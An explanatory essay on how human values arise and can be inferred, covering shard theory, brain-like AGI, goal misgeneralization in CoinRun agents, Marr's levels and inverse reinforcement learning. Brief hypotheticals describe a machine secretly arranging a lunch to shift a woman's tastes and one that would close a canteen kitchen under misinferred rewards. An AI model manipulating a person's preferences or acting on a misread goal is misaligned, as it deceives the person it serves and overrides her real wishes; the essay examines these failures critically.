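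One reply is that the brain might form the same concepts in the same places in everyone. Turner answered that people born blind develop very different functional areas, so a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in them. If people cared about each other because of such a circuit, blind people would care less. Turner put the chance that genes have direct access to several interesting mental events at about 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with another researcher, and later lowered it to 3%.

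Commenters suggested ways around the problem. Organisms regulated hunger and avoided danger long before they had complex brains, so genes could connect a newer brain to those older control systems through the brain's sense of the body's internal state. Genes could also supply a crude detector that, at a critical age, is right often enough to pick out the correct learned concept, which then takes over. For example, newly hatched ducklings follow the first large moving thing they see, which is usually their mother but can be a person.

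These suggestions limit what follows from Turner's claim that genes lack direct access to concepts, but they don't refute it. A value can be nearly universal even if no gene specifies it, as long as inborn circuits and ordinary experience reliably lead to it. Peter Carruthers may hold a similar view of culture. In *Innateness in Mind*, he discusses proposals that people have inborn emotional learning mechanisms that let them acquire their culture's values quickly.

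Some alignment researchers think culture plays the main role in shaping values. They argue that once people have enough food and safety, inborn rewards provide little guidance, and people rely on ideas about what they *should* do, which they learn mostly through language. Good and bad associations then spread between concepts that often occur together. If the woman keeps hearing vegan food mentioned alongside kindness, her approval of kindness may spread to vegan food before she has tried any. This theory is speculative, but it explains her conclusion about lamb more easily than the rewards she got from past lunches do. It also implies that her values depend on what she happened to hear other people say.

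### The learning and steering parts of the brain

If genes don't contain concepts such as friendship and justice, inborn circuits must make people care about friendship and justice in some other way. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, proposes a detailed mechanism in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of posts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that works like a brain. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and starts with random connections. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn reactions and sends rewards to the Learning Subsystem.

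The third post, *Two subsystems*, compares people with squirrels. The two may have roughly similar learning algorithms, but a human brainstem might reward high social status, while a squirrel's might reward burying nuts. On this view, all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the steering part.

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's explanation of why people laugh at jokes even though the steering part has no concept of a joke. An inborn circuit produces laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the person is basically safe, as when somebody tickles a baby. Other circuits, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the steering part is about to do. One of them learns which patterns of thought usually come before laughter. These patterns become more abstract as the child grows up, until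 purely social awkwardness can also trigger laughter.

Byrnes revised the series in January 2026 and kept the division. *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety* gives further reasons for tracing friendship and justice to the steering part. If MuZero, a program that learns to play games, always received a reward of zero, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. Researchers have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and social behaviour, and others that control aggression. The MuZero argument shows that a learner of that kind needs some source of reward, but not that everything it comes to care about is just a means to reward.

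*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) finds support for the division in atlases of the mouse brain. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus and brainstem have the most varied ones. This makes sense if a learning system grows by repeating the same units while each inborn drive needs specialized cells. However, the hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing and swallowing, which would need specialized cells whether or not compassion starts there. More direct evidence comes from cases, cited by Chen and Macosko, in which people felt despair, shame or extreme generosity when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus.

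The division is still controversial. Many evolutionary psychologists think the cortex contains inborn modules for particular tasks, and would reject the claim that it starts out random. Byrnes's account of how social instincts attach to concepts is also unfinished, and he calls his latest paper on it, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a sketch. But both sides agree that adult values come from both inborn factors and a person's history, and disagree about how much each contributes.

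### One learning process, two histories

Two people with exactly the same inborn machinery could still end up with different values. Suppose the lunch chooser has an identical twin who grew up in another family. Both get a reward of 1 from a filling meal and another 2 from having company. Each twin gives every dish a value, starting at 0. After a meal, they correct the dish's value by half the prediction error, which moves it halfway towards the reward the meal brought.

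As a child, the woman eats curry with her grandmother and salad alone. Her twin eats curry alone and salad with cousins.

| After | Her curry | Her salad | Twin's curry | Twin's salad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 meal of each | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 meals of each | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 3 meals of each | 2.63 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2.63 |

Both now work in offices and eat alone, so either dish would bring a reward of 1. The woman chooses curry because it has the higher value. Without company, its value falls to 1.81, then 1.41, then 1.20, approaching 1 but never falling to salad's 0.88. She therefore never goes back to salad, and her twin never goes back to curry.

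The twins have the same objective, learning rule and architecture, but opposite preferences, which their later lunches will never change. Neither is mistaken about reward, since neither would gain by switching. A description that left out their childhoods would fit both twins equally well.

Genes can still influence people's values. *The heritability of human values* criticizes shard theory from the standpoint of behaviour genetics, which studies how far genes account for differences between people. For example, genes might make company more rewarding for some people than for others, and so affect many of their adult values without specifying any of those values directly.

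### Agents that learned the wrong goal

The twins developed tastes for whatever happened to accompany their rewards, and something similar happened in early experiments with artificial agents. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; conference version 2022) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

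They called this **goal misgeneralization**, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Their formal definition requires that the agent get little reward in the new environment, and that its behaviour be more probable if it is optimizing some reward function than if it is a device that optimizes nothing. The second condition excludes agents that lose their abilities.

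*CoinRun* (2023) gives figures for a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, and the extra 3.63 percentage points may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Small changes in training had a large effect on the goals agents learned. Langosco and colleagues' agents learned a much better goal when the coin was placed at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure, and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later went for coins anywhere in the level.

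Another result from Langosco and colleagues seems even more relevant to human values. In one game, agents collected keys to open chests, and only the chests brought a reward. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents still tended to collect all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. People who keep saving long after they have enough may have learned to value money in much the same way.

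In the other result, the CoinRun agent's actor, which chooses its moves, had learned to move in a particular direction, while its critic, which forecasts reward, had learned to favour a particular location. A researcher looking for the agent's goal would have found a different one in each part, and neither was the coin.

Later work has made the problem easier to solve. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in the new levels without reward information and went back for coins that the standard agent missed. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the usual training objective, maximizing average reward, with minimizing worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got.

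Suppose the coin is somewhere unusual in one level out of 1,000, and an agent that always runs right misses it. On average, the agent loses only 0.01 out of 10 per level, so training for average reward hardly penalizes it. But its worst-case regret is 10, the same as if it never got a coin. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training comes close to maximizing average reward, but not when it comes close to minimizing worst-case regret. In experiments on simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the best solution.

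These experiments show that a correct reward function doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the intended goal. They are weaker evidence about human values, since the agents were small networks playing simple games. "Go right" may describe such an agent's behavior without being represented inside the agent, just as "chase other flies" describes a housefly's behavior without being represented inside the fly.

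### Why people do not value fitness

Biological fitness is roughly the number of surviving descendants an organism can be expected to leave. Natural selection favours traits that increase it, but few people try to have as many descendants as they can. Langosco and colleagues note that people care more about things like food and love, and compare these to the false goals their agents learned.

Evolution had several obstacles to producing brains that reward fitness itself. As Asterisk explains, a reward for surviving or reproducing would come far too late to teach a young animal anything, whereas food and company come every day, so an animal can learn from them. No sense organ detects fitness, and if Turner is right, genes could not locate the concept of it in an adult's brain. Langosco and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that learners with limited experience often do better on the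 true objective when they train on a substitute. Selection for fitness can therefore favour animals that never aim at it.

The substitutes stop working well when the environment changes. In Chen and Macosko's example, caribou time their migration by day length, but the plants they eat grow according to temperature. As the climate warms, the caribou still migrate at the same time and miss the best of the food. People still like sugar, though it is no longer scarce, and many use contraception to have sex without having children.

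The comparison with CoinRun is imperfect because natural selection doesn't train a person's choices directly. It shaped inborn rewards over many generations, and those rewards shape each person's values over a lifetime. An inborn reward for company can therefore diverge from fitness, and a value learned through that reward, such as a fondness for curry, can diverge from company.

Second, the designers of the CoinRun agents wanted them to get the coin, so running past it was a failure by the designers' standard. Evolution has no intentions, so people can't fall short of them. If the woman learned that she cares about her friends because alliances helped her ancestors reproduce, that would explain her affection without giving her any reason to prefer descendants to friends. A machine that took her fitness as its goal would have urged her, when she was younger, to donate as many eggs as possible,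 and she could reasonably have refused because she didn't want to.

### A description of values or a recipe

Poggio's argument for the learning level works best for abilities such as recognition, which can be checked against an outside standard. Two machines that learn to recognize dogs by different routes should still agree about which animals are dogs. But twins who learned by the same route can disagree about what to have for lunch, and nobody can say which of them learned correctly. An objective, a learning rule and an architecture can therefore explain how a person comes to have values without specifying which values she has.

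In principle, the recipe and a complete record of her experience would together determine her preferences, if chance played no part. But the record would be enormous, and an engineer would still have to run the process to see what it produced. The result would be a model of her present brain, which the engineer could have studied directly.

Unlike a list of her current preferences, the recipe can be used to predict how those preferences would change. If the canteen introduces soup, which is not on the list, the learning rule implies that she will probably come to like it if she first eats it with a friend. This matters for any proposal that defines her values by what she would want after reflection, because reflecting also changes her.

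Byrnes wants to apply the recipe to brain-like AGI. He asks which reward function and training environment would make such an AGI care whether people live or die, and says that nobody knows. An answer would make it possible to build an agent with values of its own, perhaps good ones. Parents similarly influence a child's values, though the child may still disagree with them about, for example, eating lamb.

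A machine that is supposed to serve a particular woman needs more than a specification defining her values as whatever her learning process produces, because it could satisfy that specification by changing what she learns. Suppose curry has become expensive, and three solitary lunches have lowered its value to 1.20, while salad is still at 0.88. The machine arranges for a friend to join her for one salad. The value of salad rises to 1.94, and she chooses it herself the next day. The learning rule treats that lunch like any other, but if she found out that the machine had arranged it, she might well feel that it had tampered with her tastes.

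## Values at many levels of organization

The machine changed the woman's taste for salad by inviting a friend to lunch. A drug that altered how her neurons respond to dopamine might have had the same effect. The invitation acts on the whole person and the drug acts on molecules, with synapses, neurons and circuits in between. Each of these parts has a function that may differ from the person's goal, so anyone looking for "the goal of her brain" has to decide how much of the brain to include.

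### Three meanings of "level"

Patricia Churchland, a philosopher, and Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist, distinguished three senses in which brain researchers use the word "level":

- A **level of analysis** is a kind of question about a system. Marr's three levels are of this sort.
- A **level of organization** is a scale of parts and wholes. For example, molecules make up neurons, and neurons make up circuits.
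- A **level of processing** is a stage on the route that information takes through the brain. The cells in the nose that detect the smell of curry are at a low level, and cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, several steps later, are at a higher one. The order is only approximate, because many connections also run backwards.

A cell in the nose and a cell in the cortex are at different levels of processing but the same level of organization. "High-level values" could mean values that explain the purpose of a person's choices, values that belong to the whole brain rather than its cells, or values that the brain computes many steps after sensory input.

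In *What Is Computational Neuroscience?*, Churchland, Koch and Sejnowski listed ten levels of organization: molecules, membranes, synapses, neurons, nuclei (clusters of neurons), circuits, networks, layers, maps and systems. A map is a group of neurons whose arrangement matches something outside it. In some maps, for example, neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring points on the retina. The largest of these structures are more than 100 million times the size of the smallest.

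### From many scales to many tasks

Marr's scheme has only one level for all this physical structure. Churchland and colleagues thought that one was too few, and their argument runs as follows:

1. The brain has organized structure at many scales.
2. At each scale, researchers can ask what the structure does and what it contributes to the rest of the brain.
3. So there are many levels of implementation, each with its own task.
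4. Different tasks probably require different procedures, so there are many algorithmic descriptions too.

Their example is the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends to other neurons. A typical neuron at rest has a voltage of about −70 millivolts across its membrane, and it fires if the voltage reaches about −55. Suppose three inputs change the voltage by +12, +9 and −4 millivolts. Together they raise it by 17, to −53, and the neuron fires. If the last input were −8 instead, the voltage would reach only −57 and the neuron would not fire. Real neurons are more complicated, but many models treat them this way.

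For someone studying how ions cross the membrane, the pulse is the result of a computation that depends on whether the inputs add up to at least 15 millivolts. For someone studying how neurons communicate, all that matters is whether a pulse arrived, and the ions are the implementation. The same event can therefore belong to Marr's top level, computation, or his bottom level, implementation, depending on what is being studied.

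This complicates the proposal that values are physical signals at the implementation level, because something is an implementation only in relation to a larger system. A dopamine neuron helps implement the woman's learning about lunch, but it also performs its own task, which its membranes and molecules implement.

Churchland and colleagues called these levels of organization "separable conceptually but not detachable physically", since a neuron does what it does only because of its synapses and its place in a circuit. They also thought researchers draw the boundaries between levels partly to suit their techniques, and might have drawn them in the wrong places.

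### Grain and context

The philosopher Ron McClamrock proposed a way to keep Marr's three questions without limiting the brain to three levels. In *Marr's Three Levels* (1991), he argued that Marr had combined two different changes of description.

A change of *grain* breaks an activity into smaller ones, while a change of *context* adds or removes the role that something plays in a larger system. Moving from the top level of Marr's account of the cash register to the middle level changes both. The grain becomes finer because "adding up the prices" becomes a series of steps with single digits. The context is left out because the description stops mentioning prices and treats the digits as marks to manipulate.

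One of the two changes can happen without the other. In McClamrock's example, the same air valve in a carburettor is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. The valve is the same size in both descriptions, and only its surroundings differ. The same is true of human actions. A man who takes a lighter from his pocket might be about to light a birthday candle or break a promise to stop smoking, and looking more closely at his fingers would not show which.

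McClamrock thought that the number of levels of organization in a brain is something for researchers to discover, and that they can ask three kinds of question at each one:

- How does this structure work, taken by itself?
- What do its parts contribute to the larger system?
- How do its most basic parts do what they do?

These questions correspond roughly to Marr's algorithmic, computational and implementation levels. The answer to the implementation question need not be physical, because a basic command in one computer program may be carried out by another program with its own algorithm.

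In 1985, the psychologist Donald Broadbent argued that the network models of James McClelland and David Rumelhart described only how the brain implements the algorithms in standard psychological theories. McClelland and Rumelhart replied that their models were at the algorithmic level, and so competed with those theories. McClamrock saw no point in arguing over which theories were really at that level, because a brain could have one algorithm at a coarse grain and another at a finer one. The same could be true of the lunch chooser. A circuit that only compares dishes could consist of neurons that each add up their inputs on a scale.

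Gualtiero Piccinini reached a similar view by thinking about mechanisms. In a blog post, *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, he called Marr's distinction "a mess" and pointed out that brain systems are made of areas, areas of networks, and networks of neurons. Researchers can ask at each level what something does and how its parts do it. Boone and Piccinini (2015), in *The cognitive neuroscience revolution*, added that every level contains structures that perform functions, so no level is purely functional or structural. Each level implements the one above it, up to the whole organism and its interactions with other organisms.

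Piccinini disagrees with Churchland and Sejnowski about whether every level has an algorithm. Churchland and colleagues define computation so broadly that a rock counts as a computer if somebody uses its shadow to tell the time. Boone and Piccinini require a computer to manipulate signals according to rules that depend on differences within the signals, such as the timing of a neuron's pulses. Many circuits meet this condition, but below some level the explanation involves only ions and membranes. If Boone and Piccinini are right, step 4 of the multiplicity argument fails for the smallest parts of the brain, though the first three steps still hold.

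### What Marr meant

Bechtel and Shagrir reply that Marr's levels are perspectives on a mechanism, not levels of organization, so finding ten scales in the brain does not refute him. They illustrate the algorithmic perspective with a design in which two components inhibit each other. Under a wide range of conditions, this design acts as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and then stays on until the input falls much lower. Researchers worked out how it behaves by studying gene regulation inside cells, but the design does not depend on what the components are or their size.

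The two kinds of level differ most clearly in how their levels are related. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir explain in *Integrating computation into the mechanistic hierarchy in the cognitive and neural sciences* that levels of organization are related as parts to wholes, but an implementation is not part of what it implements. Logic gates, for example, are parts of a circuit. But a computer might represent the digit 1 by any voltage between 5 and 10 volts, and that voltage would implement the digit without being part of it.

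They find both relations in research on reward. Learning from reward is a computation whose parts are choosing an action and then re-evaluating it, and re-evaluating it includes computing a prediction error. According to one leading model, the parts of the brain involved are neurons in the striatum, which hold the values of actions, neurons in the pallidum, which select an action, and dopamine neurons, which carry the prediction error. These neurons implement the computations but are not parts of them.

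Bechtel and Shagrir are probably right that Marr's levels are questions, but someone still has to decide which system to ask them about. Marr could take this for granted with the cash register, because the register is obviously what adds up the prices. The choice is less obvious when the subject is what a person values.

### A smoker who wants to quit

Suppose the colleague who eats curry because he had it the day before also smokes. He wants to quit so that he will live to see his daughter grow up. Three of the systems involved are a type of receptor, the reward circuit and the man himself, and Marr's three questions apply to each.

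| System | What does it do, and why? | By what steps? | What carries out the steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptor | Passes on a chemical message, so that one cell can influence another | Opens when the chemical binds to it, stops responding for a while, then resets | Five protein subunits around a channel for ions |
| Reward circuit | Forecasts reward, so that he repeats what has paid off | Compares each reward with the forecast and corrects the forecast by part of the error | Dopamine neurons, the neurons that inhibit them, and their connections with other areas |
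| Whole person | Tries to stop smoking, so that he will see his daughter grow up | Sets a date, throws away his cigarettes, buys nicotine patches and avoids other smokers | His brain and body, including the receptors and the reward circuit |

The receptor normally responds to acetylcholine, a chemical neurons use to signal to each other, but nicotine also binds to the receptor. *New Insights in the Involvement of the Endocannabinoid System and Natural Cannabinoids* describes its three states: closed but ready to respond, open, and closed and unresponsive. One type of the receptor, α4β2, appears to be the main route to nicotine dependence. By Boone and Piccinini's definition, the steps in this row are probably just physical changes, not an algorithm.

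*Minimal Circuit Model of Reward Prediction Error Computations* (Deperrois, Moiseeva and Gutkin, 2019) simulates how these receptors might affect the reward circuit. Some neurons hold back the dopamine neurons, and acetylcholine keeps these inhibiting neurons active. In the model, nicotine makes their receptors unresponsive, which weakens the inhibition, so the dopamine neurons respond more strongly to rewards. This is a hypothesis about a simplified circuit, and it requires fairly high acetylcholine. When acetylcholine is low, the model predicts that nicotine will reduce dopamine activity instead.

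A larger dopamine response could change what he learns. Suppose a cigarette brings him a reward of 2 and a walk brings 2.5, but nicotine raises the signal for the cigarette by half, to 3. His forecast for the cigarette starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the signal each time he smokes one.

| After | Forecast without the inflation | Forecast with the inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cigarette | 1.00 | 1.50 |
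| 2 cigarettes | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 cigarettes | 1.75 | 2.63 |

The inflation makes the cigarette look better than the walk after three tries. Without it, the forecast would approach 2 and the walk would always look better. *App-Based Mindfulness Training Predicts Reductions in Smoking Behavior* used a similar rule to estimate how rewarding real smokers expected smoking to be, updating the estimate each time they used an app to deal with a craving.

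The conflict between the reward circuit and the whole person is common. In 2022, 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked wanted to quit and 53.3% had tried in the past year, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded, according to *Adult Smoking Cessation* by VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues. *Neural substrates of smoking and reward cue reactivity in smokers* reports that most attempts fail within 10 days, and that numerous studies attribute these failures to cravings triggered by cues such as lighters and cigarette packs.

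Suppose an engineer decides that values belong at the computational level and builds a machine to pursue whatever goal it finds there. The machine will bring the man cigarettes if it serves his reward circuit, but will help him throw them away if it serves the whole person. If it serves the receptor, it is hard to say what it should do. Perhaps it should keep him away from nicotine, which stops the receptor from responding to acetylcholine. That would match the man's own wish to avoid cigarettes, but only by coincidence, because his daughter would play no part in the machine's goal.

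All three goals come from the same column of the table, so choosing one of Marr's levels does not settle what the machine should do. Specifying a value therefore requires choosing a system as well as a level. The engineer could also add more rows to the table, such as one for a neuron or one for a household in which his wife also wants him to quit.

The engineer also cannot pick the right system by finding the part whose removal has the largest effect. Experiments with genetically altered mice suggest that the α4β2 receptor plays the most prominent role in getting animals to take nicotine, but this does not show that the receptor contains the desire for nicotine. Boone and Piccinini argue that molecular events only partially explain behaviour, because the same event has different effects in different structures. A full explanation would also have to trace these effects through neurons, circuits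 and larger systems to the whole animal in its surroundings.

### No single level

A bolder conclusion is that no single level holds a person's values. Some biologists already describe goals at every scale of a living body. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) compares systems by how far their goals can extend in space and time. A bacterium tracks the sugar around it, while a person can store sugar for a cake or work to stabilize world food prices over the next century. By this measure, the man's plan to see his daughter grow up extends much further than anything his receptors do.

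Influence also runs in both directions between these scales. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes how a person's abstract social goals filter down to control the flow of ions across muscle cell membranes. When the man throws away his cigarettes for his daughter's sake, his plan has to affect ions in his arm. When he sees a lighter, events among his neurons can change what he plans to do next. The article connects this two-way influence with the idea that there is "no privileged level of causation".

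On this view, the man's values are a pattern in how the levels affect one another, so his wish to quit is not located in any one row of the table. The wish has to affect his circuits or muscles to make any difference to what he does, and without a connection to his plans, the activity in those circuits would just be chemistry. An engineer who described only one level would miss the pattern.

This argument shows that the man's wish depends on events at every scale, but not that the content of the wish is spread across those scales. A printed sentence depends on ink, paper and a printer, but that doesn't mean part of its meaning is in the ink. Even if no level has a special role in causing the wish, one level could still be the right one for describing what he cares about. The argument does show that an engineer who wants to know whether the man will keep his wish or act on it has to look at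 more than one level.

### Whose goals count

The obvious objection is that only the whole person's goals have any authority. A receptor has a "goal" in the sense that a thermostat does, and nobody owes it anything. Unlike the man who says he wants to quit, it can't give reasons, make a promise or regret breaking one. He is also the one who will live with the result of quitting or not.

McClamrock's point about context supports the objection. If the function of a part is what it contributes to the whole, the part has no independent claim against the whole. On this account, a reward circuit that leads a man towards an early death is functioning badly. Cancer is an even clearer case, since no one would include a tumour's goals in a value specification for the patient. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* describes cancer cells as parts that have disconnected from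 the collective, pursue tiny goals and treat the rest of the body as their environment.

People who smoke often treat their own circuits in much the same way. VanFrank and colleagues found that 38.3% of those who had tried to quit used counselling or medication, most often nicotine patches. A patch supplies nicotine to the same receptors as a cigarette, so someone who wears one is using those receptors to serve his plan to quit.

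The reply is that control is distributed among the parts, and "the whole person" is not a separate controller above them. The plan to quit is a product of many circuits, including the one that learned to enjoy his daughter's company, and the same circuits can produce a different plan a few hours later. *From Occasional Choices to Inevitable Musts* (Metin and Sengor, 2012) presents a model of nicotine addiction that covers levels from molecules to whole brain systems. The model can behave like an addict, a non-addict or someone who is indecisive. A model like this does not need to label one of those patterns as the person and the others as interference.

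This reply is a weaker argument about authority than it looks. It shows that the whole person has less control than he might think, but not that a circuit has authority because it usually determines what he does. For example, a man's nine failed attempts to quit don't show that he never wanted to.

The reply is a stronger objection to the idea that the whole person has a single set of goals. Nearly a third of the smokers in the American survey did not report wanting to quit. Some may have weighed the risks and decided that they like smoking, while years of inflated rewards may have shaped the decision for others. VanFrank and colleagues also warn that people may answer such surveys in the way that sounds best, so some who reported wanting to quit may not have wanted to very much.

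A smoker can be sincere and still disagree with himself. Suppose he asks a machine in the morning to lock up his cigarettes, then asks for them back in the evening, when he is irritable and can't concentrate. He says he has thought about it and would rather quit next week. An engineer who had defined the system whose values matter as his reward circuit would return the cigarettes. But an engineer who had defined it as the whole person would still have to choose between the two requests, because the whole person made both.

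## Whether choices reveal values without a look inside

The smoker asked a machine to lock up his cigarettes in the morning, then asked for them back in the evening. Both requests are consistent with his wanting to quit and having a lapse, but also with his wanting to smoke and having put on a show of good intentions that morning.

People who place values at the computational level often hope to infer them from behaviour, because an agent's goals should show in what it does, whatever its machinery. If behaviour fits several sets of values equally well, they need other evidence, and the brain is an obvious place to look.

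### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the ambiguity is very general. They describe a person as a pair. The reward function *R* scores every action in every situation, and the **planner** *p* is the rule that turns those scores into behaviour, whether well or badly. The behaviour is a policy π, which specifies what the person does in each situation. An observer who knows π has to find a pair that satisfies

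$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose the lunch chooser always takes curry if she can, and otherwise prefers salad to cake. At least three pairs fit.

| Planner | Curry | Salad | Cake | Best lunch by these scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer: takes the dish with the highest score | 3 | 2 | 1 | Curry |
| Minimizer: takes the dish with the lowest score | −3 | −2 | −1 | Cake |
| Fixed habit: takes curry, or else salad, whatever the scores | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any of them |

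All three pairs predict the same lunch on every menu, but a machine maximizing her score would bring her curry, cake or anything at all, depending on which pair it used.

Watching her for longer would not help. She and her colleague could be told apart because they reacted differently to burnt curry, but a fixed habit can include a rule about burnt curry too. Even when Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, the ambiguity remains.

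Behaviour alone rules out no reward function, because for any reward function *R* and any policy π, there is a planner that ignores *R* and produces π. A machine that acts on a guess about the reward function could therefore do very badly. Whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible.

### Why simplicity is not enough

Scientists often have many hypotheses that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. An observer could do the same with planners and rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of its shortest program, and found that some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits. The proof goes roughly as follows:

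1. Take the simplest pair that fits the person's behaviour. Applying its planner to its reward function gives the policy, so a short addition turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy.
2. Another short addition turns the policy into an absurd pair. One such pair has a planner that follows the policy whatever the scores, and a reward of 0 for everything. Another has a maximizer, and a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for anything else. A third has a minimizer and the same rewards with the signs reversed.
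3. So each absurd pair is at most slightly longer than the simplest pair.

If the simplest pair takes 10,000 bits and each addition takes 50, no absurd pair needs more than 10,100 bits. The pair with the maximizer implies that the person has never made a mistake, although it may look harmless.

A similar trick gives every sensible pair of planner and scores an opposite that produces the same behaviour. In the opposite pair, every score has its sign reversed, and the planner reverses the signs back before using them. The program is hardly longer, but everything the person loves now appears as something they hate.

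The proof is limited because the length of the additions depends on the programming language, and someone could contrive a language in which the sensible pair has a one-symbol name. Armstrong and Mindermann say that taking running time into account doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd pairs, but probably not mixtures of them.

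They also believe, but have not proved, that sensible pairs are *more* complex than absurd ones. Their main reason is that a sensible pair has to record exactly how each bias distorts each choice, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

The conjecture matters because a standard simplicity rule halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of length, so an absurd pair only 20 bits longer than the sensible one would be about a million times less likely. The proof therefore shows that simplicity doesn't guarantee the right answer, but the conjecture is needed to show that it favours a wrong one.

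### What stays open with a known planner

Suppose the observer somehow knows the planner, and only the rewards are in doubt. For single lunches, this leaves little to worry about. It leaves much more when one choice leads to another, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out in detail. One change that never affects optimal behaviour is **potential shaping**:

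$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here *s* is the present situation, *a* the action, *s′* the next situation and γ the discount factor. Φ can assign any number to each situation, as long as it assigns 0 where the process ends. Over a whole course of events, the added terms cancel except for the one for the starting situation, which no action can change.

Moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same also makes no difference. Skalse and colleagues call this redistribution.

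The hungry person from earlier can take a biscuit worth 1 or join a queue with an 80% chance of a meal, and the discount factor is 0.9. The shaped rewards below come from setting Φ to 3 for standing in the queue and 0 everywhere else.

| Rewards | Joining the queue | Meal | No meal | Biscuit | Expected future reward of the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.16 |
| Shaped | 1.7 | 0 | −3 | 1 | 1.16 |
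| Redistributed | −1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.16 |

These rewards describe very different people. With the shaped rewards, she likes joining queues, hates leaving empty-handed and gets nothing from the meal itself. With the redistributed rewards, she would rather go without a meal than have one. Yet she joins the queue in each case, and an observer who knew exactly how often she made mistakes still could not tell which rewards were hers.

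This is harmless if a machine only has to choose between the same queue and the same biscuit. Skalse and colleagues point out that it can matter a great deal when the environment changes. If the canteen starts guaranteeing a meal, the queue is worth 1.7 with the original or the shaped rewards. With the redistributed rewards it is worth only 0.8, which is less than the biscuit. A machine that used the redistributed rewards could do better still by closing the kitchen, because queueing without getting a meal would then be worth 2.6.

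Economists have long had the same problem. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) show that the exponential choice model fits any behaviour perfectly if the reward for each action is set to the logarithm of its probability. If β is 1, the hungry person joins the queue 54% of the time, so joining gets a reward of about −0.62 and the biscuit about −0.78. The meal itself gets no reward, so someone who relied on this fit would expect her to keep joining the queue after the canteen ran out of food.

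Observers can reduce the ambiguity by assuming more. Rawat and Rust explain that an observer can infer the rewards from behaviour if they know the discount factor, the person's beliefs about the consequences of each action, and the reward for one action in every situation. Watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments can also determine the rewards, up to a constant.

Small errors in these assumptions can cause large errors in the inferred rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for equivalent ones, to 1, for opposites. They proved that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor, the error in the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. In the queue example, changing the discount factor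 from 0.9 to 0.5 makes the queue worth 0.2 with the original rewards and 1.4 with the shaped ones, so the two sets of rewards then predict different choices.

This is a worst case, and inverse reinforcement learning can work well in practice. Rawat and Rust report that researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer which routes travellers prefer, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. The task is easier because drivers mostly want to arrive quickly and safely, and because tomorrow's roads are much like today's. Neither condition holds for a person's values in general. Even with the best choice of environments, an observer could not tell whether the woman is a maximizer or a minimizer.

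### What other evidence adds

Armstrong and Mindermann don't rule out knowing what other people want. People constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and they often agree. Behaviour alone can't support these judgments, so people must share some assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these **normative assumptions**.

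The assumption that people tend to get what they want, for example, excludes the minimizer. Assuming that people always choose what is best for them would be too strong, because it would count every mistake as a preference. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest assuming instead that people make good use of limited thinking time, which might avoid the ambiguity. Such assumptions are reasonable, but they come from the observer, and observers who assume different amounts of rationality will infer different values from the same lunches.

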